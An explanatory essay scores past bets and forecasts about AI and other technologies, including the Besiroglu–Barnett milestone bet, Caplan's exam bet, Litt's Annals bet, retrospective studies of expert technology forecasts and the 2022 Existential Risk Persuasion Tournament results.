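Olympiad gold was also one of the seven events in the bet that Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett offered in April 2022, when they disputed a warning that AI was close to extremely dangerous capabilities. They bet that at most one of these would happen by the start of 2026:

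- an AI scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects
- an AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- an AI solves over 80% of the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt
- an AI wins Olympiad gold
- a laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or with $1 billion worth of computing hardware
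- a robot washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed without breaking them
- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The pair also offered a version that ran to 2030, in which their opponents had to risk three dollars to win one. The break-even probability of two or more milestones was 50% in the first version and 75% in the second. A critic pointed out that the original warning had only put the chance of dangerous AI within a few years above 30%, so its author could consistently refuse both bets. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should think the milestones much more likely. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the probability had to be above 50%.

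People also disagreed about which abilities would come first. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while good self-driving cars and dishwashing robots still didn't exist. Others replied that a system could be very dangerous if it was excellent at writing software but clumsy in the physical world. The person who wrote the warning thought only the MMLU and programming milestones were likely in the world they had imagined.

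Two people took the bet. By November 2022, Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and about two years and nine months before the deadline. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December that year, about two years before the deadline. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* gives these dates at the top.

In Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said he lost because his AI timelines were too long in general and because he had not thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends on the tests, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot. He also noted that random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, which makes 80% less impressive than it looks. In hindsight, he thought the bet was bad even for someone who expected AGI to take a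 long time, and he was surprised that more people had not accepted it.

Barnett paid before he thought he had lost because he expected that he could win only through a technicality, which he thought would not be very interesting, and he wanted to settle the matter. An early concession is a forecast by the loser, so it can be wrong. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the option to return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", meaning that AI progress was slower than they feared.

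### Images, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image model, could draw all the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought a few months of research would probably fix this. Vitor thought a real solution might require an AI with general human-level understanding.

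They agreed on five descriptions, one of which was a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one image was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won. He had seen results from Google's Imagen and thought it had succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Readers complained that the pictures were not quite right. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to evaluate AI output, asked his team to check the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The llama did not really have a bell on its tail, and the farmer did not look much like one or seem to be in a cathedral. Alexander agreed to wait for the deadline.

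Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* traces the scores over the three years:

| Date | Best model tested | Correct out of 5 | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had said 3) | Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

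Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was also wrong. He had expected AI to reach the milestone within a few months, and it took about two and a half years even by his own scoring. The three-year deadline let him win despite being much too optimistic. Others were too optimistic as well. Before the January 2024 test, participants in a prediction market put the chance of success at 62%, and some were furious with Chen when the model fell one picture short.

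Vitor's prediction failed more clearly, since image models passed the test without anything like human-level ability at most other tasks. A defender of Vitor could say that five short descriptions did not test "truly solving" the problem. The winning model made mistakes when Alexander gave it a longer description, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key. He regards this as a difference of degree, similar to the limits of a person's working memory, but admits he can't prove it.

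### Caplan's exams, 2023 to 2029

Barnett had taken the optimistic side of another bet before he conceded the first. In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, the economist who had never lost a settled bet, gave ChatGPT one of his labour economics exams. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan then agreed to bet Barnett $500 that no AI would do well on his exams by 30 January 2029.

Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms of his wager with Barnett. An AI that Barnett chooses will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each, and Caplan will grade its answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets at least an A-minus on five of the six. If an exam or its grading seems unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another economist both bettors accept. Barnett paid his $500 at the start.

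Caplan argued mainly from a base rate, or how often similar claims had been true in the past. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. One reader replied that a person who always applies this rule will be right about 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world. The rule is also little help in predicting an exam score, because a technology can disappoint most of its enthusiasts and still pass an economics midterm.

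GPT-4 came out two months later. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded its answers as strictly as he could and gave it 66 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029, and he wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

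He first suspected that the model had seen his published answers during training. To check, he gave it a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it earned another A and the highest score in the class. This was much better evidence than the first result because it removed the most obvious alternative explanation.

Caplan still refused to concede. He gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. In early 2025, Manifold traders put his chance at 7%. He does not appear to have conceded since, and nobody seems to have run the full six-exam test.

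Caplan's refusal to concede is reasonable if he cares about the money. With a 12.5% chance of winning $500 and an 87.5% chance of losing it, he expects to lose $375. Conceding would lose him $500, so waiting is worth $125, plus whatever inflation saves him. Barnett gave up a similar chance in his own bet because he wanted it settled. Whether a bettor concedes early therefore depends partly on temperament and on who is holding the stake. Caplan's admission that his prediction had failed is more informative than his bet still being open.

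### A paper for the *Annals*, 2025 to 2026

Besiroglu had lost a bet as a sceptic in 2023, but he won as an optimist in 2026. When he and Daniel Litt made their bet in March 2025, Litt expected AI to do high-quality mathematical research "probably in the next couple of decades". He thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in a paper worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030, but quite unlikely that it would produce one on its own.

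On Manifold, Besiroglu specified that the bet required papers in number theory as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025. The AI had to work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. It also had to be able to do this repeatedly, unless it produced one exceptionally important result. Litt based the budget on a rough estimate of what it costs for a top mathematician to produce such a paper.

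Litt described the bet as a proxy for the larger question of whether the best AI systems would be better than top mathematicians at research. He was not sure how to settle it if a model wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He hoped the outcome would be clearer than that, but planned to give Besiroglu the win if it was uncertain.

By February 2026, Litt already expected to lose. In the statement on Marginal Revolution, he said he had not been correctly calibrated about existing models, let alone future ones. He thought the error was more obvious in the mood of his comments than in their content, which had mostly been cautious.

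On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced significant new results on ten open problems. Litt conceded within days, although the deadline was more than three and a half years away and the condition had not been met. He told Be Giant that "it still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon.

Litt said he had misjudged two things, the first of which was speed. In 2025, the models knew far more mathematics than any person, and a human with that much knowledge would almost certainly have been doing very good research. The models were not, so Litt concluded that they lacked some important abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he had expected and did not need others. He thinks they still lack many of the skills that people use, but can make up for it by being far ahead in other ways.

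The second mistake was to assume that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The assumption is reasonable for humans, since someone who can prove one deep theorem usually has broad ability, and Litt had expected the models to do mathematics in a more human way. In August 2026, he said that the models' high-quality work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". The Go programs had surprised people in a similar way. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* recounts its writer's expectation that a strong program would have to imitate human thinking, and disappointment when one played well by sampling random games.

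Litt therefore lost more clearly on timing than on the larger question. An AI that can write excellent papers in a few areas comes close to meeting the terms, but it is not yet better than top mathematicians at research in general.

### How large the timing errors were

When an optimist lost, the size of the error is how long after the deadline the event happened. When a sceptic lost, it is how long before the deadline the event happened or the sceptic conceded, whichever came first.

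| Bet | Who was wrong | They expected it | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1968 | McCarthy and Michie (optimists) | Too soon | Up to about 10 years |
| Go, 1997 | Cook (optimist) | Too soon | About 1 year |
| Washington to Philadelphia, 2010 | Avent (optimist), very probably | Too soon | Not yet known |
| Robotaxis in ten cities, 2016 | Christiano (optimist) | Too soon | About 2.6 years |
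| Olympiad gold, 2021 | Christiano (sceptic) | Too late | No date given, only 8% by 2025 |
| Seven milestones, 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu (sceptics) | Too late | Conceded 2.8 and 2 years early |
| Image composition, 2022 | Vitor (sceptic) | Too late | Up to 6 months |
| Economics exams, 2023 | Caplan (sceptic), if he loses | Too late | First A almost 6 years early |
| *Annals* paper, 2025 | Litt (sceptic) | Too late | Conceded about 3.6 years early |

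These figures can understate how wrong someone was, because a bet's deadline may differ from the bettor's best guess. Litt's bet ended about three and a half years early, but he had been thinking in terms of decades. The figures can also overstate the error, because Barnett and Litt both paid before the terms had clearly been met, and the calculation leaves out the remaining wait.

The change of direction after 2021 rests on five bets that were not independent tests. They all depended on the same few years of rapid progress in large neural networks, and anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to lose all of them. The earlier losses, by contrast, involved several technologies over half a century. The kind of task may matter too. The largest recent error by an optimist was about self-driving cars, where a rare mistake can kill someone and a company needs permission to operate, while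 the sceptics lost on tests that a model can take on a computer and repeat at little cost.

Barnett and Besiroglu both changed sides after underestimating AI, which suggests that they learned from losing or from seeing that they were about to lose. Other sceptics may still win. Atwood's bet on self-driving cars runs until 2030, and a bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage runs until the end of 2027. A sceptic can lose such a bet at any time but usually has to wait for the deadline to win it, so the bets settled so far may understate how well sceptics will do overall.

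## Expert technology forecasts scored decades later

Few wagers have been settled, and the people who make them are not a random sample. Professional forecasters of the same decades published much longer lists of predictions, which researchers have since scored. The published accuracy rates range from a few per cent to nearly 90%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the scorers counted, and some from how well people could foresee different technologies.

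### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list after the deadline. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts independently rated each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that came true) through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to "What?". An item counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

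About 45% of the items passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation, which appeared on the list twice, and nuclear explosives for mining. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half in every other field. He attributed the difference to an existing trend that forecasters could extend, since computing and communication equipment had already been getting better and cheaper for some time by 1967.

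The economist John Kay thought the misses were mostly overestimates. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) wrote that anyone who had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. But a list of likely innovations can hardly show underestimates, because listed inventions that fail to appear count as misses while inventions that nobody listed are left out of the score.

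Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that for each item a responsible person could argue "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or only that they thought 90 to 95 were fairly likely. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%. Items on the main list should therefore have had probabilities above 83%.

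If they gave each of the 100 items a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was:

0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.45

That score is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The book does say that it was not trying to "predict" any particular part of the future, but its list of very likely innovations is hard to read as anything other than predictions.

### Military technology for 2020

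Forecasters of military technology did much better, at least by the standard used in Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about ground warfare in roughly 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with partial credit in between.

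The forecasts averaged 0.76 overall. Forecasts about sensing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found the same divide between information and physical technology with different forecasts and different judges.

Kott and Perconti set a fairly low standard for success. A technology passed if any developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into experimental use, even if it was not common, affordable or important in battle. They chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before they buy equipment in large numbers, and they wanted to score forecasts of technology, not politics. They also left out vague statements. But they deleted qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made some forecasts bolder than the forecasters had intended.

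The lowest score was 0.50, for weapons that hit targets in direct view, partly because the forecasters disagreed with each other. One predicted that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons by 2020, while two others expected an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. Another pair of statements conflicts similarly about electromagnetic guns. These two pairs make up four of the category's nine statements, and at most one statement in each pair could be entirely true, so the average could not have been much above 0.78 even if every other forecast had been right.

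Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. For an army, missing an important technology may be worse than a false alarm.

### Getting the date right

A stricter test is whether something happened at about the time the forecaster said it would. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine features of forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. According to Kott and Perconti, 38% to 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

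One of the study's co-authors later tested longer-range forecasts in work for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 761 usable forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents. Researchers could establish the outcomes of 435, and 152 of these (35%) succeeded under the same 30% rule.

This time the horizon made no clear difference. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The allowed error grew with the horizon, so these rates don't mean that distant events are as easy to date as near ones. A forecast made in 1967 for 2000 could be almost ten years off and still pass. The samples also differed, because Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, and these made up 60% of the later sample.

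Mullins also found that events were about equally likely to come earlier or later than forecast, so forecasters had no general tendency to expect things too soon. Success rates ranged from 18% for forecasts about the economy to 41% for those about population, with technology at 37%.

Both studies found that forecasters who extended numerical trends did better than those who relied on expert opinion. In the later study, the success rates were 48% for numerical trends and 16% for expert opinion. However, nearly all the expert-opinion forecasts came from one document, a 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Some of its predictions described things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers (the bazooka dates from 1942). The three documents that used numerical trends had success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%. With so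 few documents, it is hard to separate the effect of a method from the skill of its users or the difficulty of their subject.

The RAND report used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers between rounds. Japan's government has run large national Delphi surveys since 1971, usually about every five years, and has checked which developments in the early ones happened. It distinguishes fully realised topics from partly realised ones, so the success rate depends heavily on how much credit a partial success gets, as it does in Kott and Perconti's study.

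### Why careful scorers disagree

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is famous for predicting rapid technological progress. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that Kurzweil had been right about 115 of 147 predictions and "essentially correct" about another 12, for a total of 86%. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the list Diamandis had cited and put the figure at 7% in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

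Leniency about dates can explain only a little of this gap, because the 12 predictions that Diamandis described as a year or two off account for just 8 of the 79 percentage points. Luu and Diamandis must have disagreed about whether most of the others had come true at all.

Accuracy rates may differ partly because of who does the scoring. A futurist writing on Hinesight noticed that he and his colleagues had found their own forecasts 67% accurate and that Kurzweil claimed 78% for his, but an outside panel had judged fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's accurate. People who score their own predictions may give themselves credit for what they meant, while outsiders can judge only the wording.

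In 2022 Arb Research, a consulting firm, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes the work on his blog Cold Takes. Arb collected as much of the writers' non-fiction as it could, extracted hundreds of predictions in about eight weeks and hired contractors to help score them. It published the results and offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it corrected because of their complaints.

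Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" and that perhaps "doing futurism works fine". Karnofsky largely agreed, and thought other research on futurists was mostly ambiguous but broadly consistent with this. He added that recent work on when AI will transform society is much more careful than these writers' forecasts. It includes surveys of hundreds of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and forecasters who have practised calibration.

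Luu reached the opposite verdict after scoring people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score. He found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge at 50%, but he picked these people from memory and warns that this could have biased the comparison. He attributes the failures to applying one big idea to every subject and never seriously examining past mistakes. According to a forum summary of *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he also treats the record as evidence against current attempts to forecast the distant future.

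Two careful people can reach such different verdicts because they make different choices at several stages:

- **Which predictions to include.** Luu used famous futurists and skipped anything they said only "may" happen. Arb used three writers, and Kott and Perconti used specialists in one field.
- **What the words mean.** Arb's marker read a 1949 prediction by Heinlein as a forecast of mass space travel and marked it wrong. A reader argued that the sentence did not have to mean that.
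- **What counts as success.** Kott and Perconti report three figures for the same 81 forecasts. The average score was 76%, but 81% were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a promising direction of research.
- **What to compare the result with.** A 45% success rate is terrible for someone who claimed 90% confidence. It would be impressive if only one in ten equally ambitious inventions ever appeared.

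The last choice may explain most of the disagreement about whether futurism "works". Karnofsky asks whether long-range forecasts are good enough to be worth making, and a success rate well above zero is encouraging. Luu asks whether readers should trust confident futurists, and the same rate can be a strong reason not to. Neither can say how many of these predictions an ordinary well-informed person would have got right at the time.

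The main studies therefore answer somewhat different questions:

| Scorer | Forecasts | Horizon | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | Up to 33 years | Panel rating, by 2000 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | About 20 to 30 years | Working system exists, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | 11 years or more | Date within 30% of horizon | 14% |
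| Mullins | 435 on several subjects | 10 years or more | Date within 30% of horizon | 35% |
| Luu on Kurzweil | List that Diamandis had scored at 86% | Various | One reader's judgement | 7% |

Two of these studies scored forecasts from *The Year 2000*, so their results can be compared. Mullins could verify 32 forecasts from the book, including some about population and the economy, and 12 of them (37.5%) succeeded. That is not far from the 45% that Albright's panel gave the book's list of inventions. Scorers who have no stake in the result and use explicit rules may agree more closely than the most heated disagreements suggest.

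### The falling cost of energy technology

Cost forecasts avoid most of these disputes because the outcome is a number. They also show the opposite error from the one Kay described. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some came from experts, who gave ranges as well as best guesses. The researchers generated the others with simple models, using only data from before each forecast date.

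One type of model assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, as in Moore's law for computer chips. The other, called Wright's law, assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each time total deployment doubles. In symbols, if the cost is *c*₀ when deployment is *x*₀, then the cost at deployment *x* is:

*c* = *c*₀ (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

A larger *b* means faster learning. Suppose each doubling cuts a technology's cost by 20%. After three doublings, the cost is 0.8³, or 51%, of the original, and after six it is 26%. A forecaster who knows the learning rate exactly but expects three doublings when six occur will predict almost twice the actual cost.

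The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector. A model fitted to past data cannot account for a change of that kind, which would explain why the models erred in the same direction as the experts.

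The experts' ranges were also too narrow. Someone who underestimates progress may still include the right answer by giving a wide range, but the experts' ranges often missed it. Their ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than those from the models.

Forecasters outside the study made similar mistakes. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that most energy-economy models had underestimated how quickly people would deploy renewable energy and overestimated its cost. Under Wright's law, underestimating deployment would contribute to overestimating cost. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that decision-makers may be overestimating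 the cost of dealing with climate change as a result.

Experts can still be useful when there is little data to extend, though they are apparently better at describing a technology than at predicting its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then use the learning rates of similar technologies to estimate future costs. In tests on wind and solar technologies, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

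### Forecasts that came with probabilities

We cannot tell from most old forecasts whether the forecasters were well calibrated, even when scorers agree about what happened. Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study to find out how far Open Philanthropy should rely on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that he could learn little from the historical record.

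Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. For example, a 1964 report predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean a program that passes IQ tests, one that plays chess or something much more capable. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check, but other precise forecasts can be hard to check if nobody collected the right statistics.

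The larger problem is that forecasters rarely stated a probability. Muehlhauser also found that forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate, and that researchers usually had no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with. He was not convinced by the random guesses that the Fye and Mullins studies used as a baseline. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* that such forecasting is obviously feasible for some questions and not for others, so researchers should begin with the easiest cases.

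In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people for probabilities that certain countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022. They had chosen events that are uncommon and develop slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

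On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, with scores of 0.097 and 0.092. In a reply to critics, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same researchers measured how well people could tell the countries that changed from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

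The researchers think nuclear proliferation was easier to forecast than border changes because its causes are more regular. A country needs the technology, the money and leaders who think a bomb is worth the sanctions, whereas borders change for many local reasons. But the specialists were not always right. On average, they gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, slightly more than the non-specialists did.

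People overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, although the second error was statistically significant only in the five-year forecasts. Many also failed to raise their estimates enough for longer periods. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or higher gave lower estimates for longer periods than this formula implies.

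These results come from small groups. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They also show how a single catastrophe could reverse a ranking. The specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years of 1997, while the others gave it 13%, so the specialists scored better when no war came but would have scored worse if one had.

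### Old predictions of human-level AI

Predictions about AI have many of the same weaknesses, and for most of the field's history forecasters had no steady trend to extend. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. They found that experts disagreed widely, and that their predictions were much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. By 2020, every such prediction made by 1995 had proved too early.

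Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular suspicion that people predict great technologies will arrive just in time to benefit them. Kevin Kelly, who won the bet against Kirkpatrick Sale, had called this the Maes–Garreau law. If it were true, older people should predict earlier dates than younger people. Armstrong and Sotala found no good evidence of this, and the research project AI Impacts later concluded that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. Wishful thinking about their own lifespans therefore does not seem to explain why the early predictors were too optimistic.

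Failed predictions of this kind are also a biased sample. By 2012, the only predictions of human-level AI that could have failed were those that set too early a date. The milestone bets since 2021 have shown that people can underestimate AI as well.

### Which errors recur in which fields

Forecasters did best on information technology, where they could extend long trends in capability and price. They typically erred by expecting the same pace in other areas. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu points out that the US rise was actually only about 0.2 years per year.

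In medicine, transport and heavy weapons, forecasters more often expected too much too soon. Energy technology is also physical, but experts overestimated its future costs, perhaps because solar panels and batteries are small, standard, mass-produced products that improve more like computer chips than like aircraft. In economics and world politics, forecasters erred in both directions, and their accuracy depended on how regular the causes were.

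Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts in the relevant field did no better than other people.

AI belongs to more than one of these groups. AI software resembles the information technologies that people forecast fairly well, while robots and driverless cars also depend on physical engineering. Claims about jobs, growth or catastrophe are forecasts of effects, which Wise found to be the least reliable kind. We should therefore be very uncertain about how severe AI's effects will be, but we shouldn't assume that the predictions are too high, because Wise's comparison measures only how often forecasters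 were wrong, not whether they guessed too high or too low.

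## Forecasts of AI progress scored since 2022

Recent forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than older technology forecasts, which rarely came with probabilities. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people for numerical forecasts about specific AI tests, company revenues and public attitudes, often with deadlines only a few years away, many of which have passed.

### The tournament of 2022

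The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had four stages, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Participants had submitted their final forecasts by the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

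By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four were about AI tests, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
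| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions. They put the chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3%, while the experts put it at 8.6%. Paul Christiano had said 8% a year earlier, when he was the sceptic in his exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The gold medal therefore favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, or nearly two bits of evidence. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would give about 65 to 1, but this would greatly overstate the evidence because the same burst of progress in language models decided all of them.

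Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before the superforecasters did. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They badly underestimated both, and forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In the follow-up, AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. AI experts did better in the 2022 tournament, so neither AI expertise nor forecasting skill has been a reliable advantage.

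Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts' larger errors on climate technology may help to explain why their lead on AI did not make them more accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

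The energy experts who overestimated the future cost of solar panels and batteries made the opposite error. Someone who concluded from their mistake that all clean technology would quickly become cheap would have been wrong about hydrogen.

The participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individually they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule can't have worked on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

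The organisers also wanted to know whether people who are accurate about the near future share a view of long-run dangers. They ranked the participants by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

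### Test scores

Forecasters did much better on a set of AI tests when they predicted only one year ahead. In December 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 forecasters. Most had heard about the survey through the website's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

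| Test | Task | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

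(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the AI starts with and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution.)

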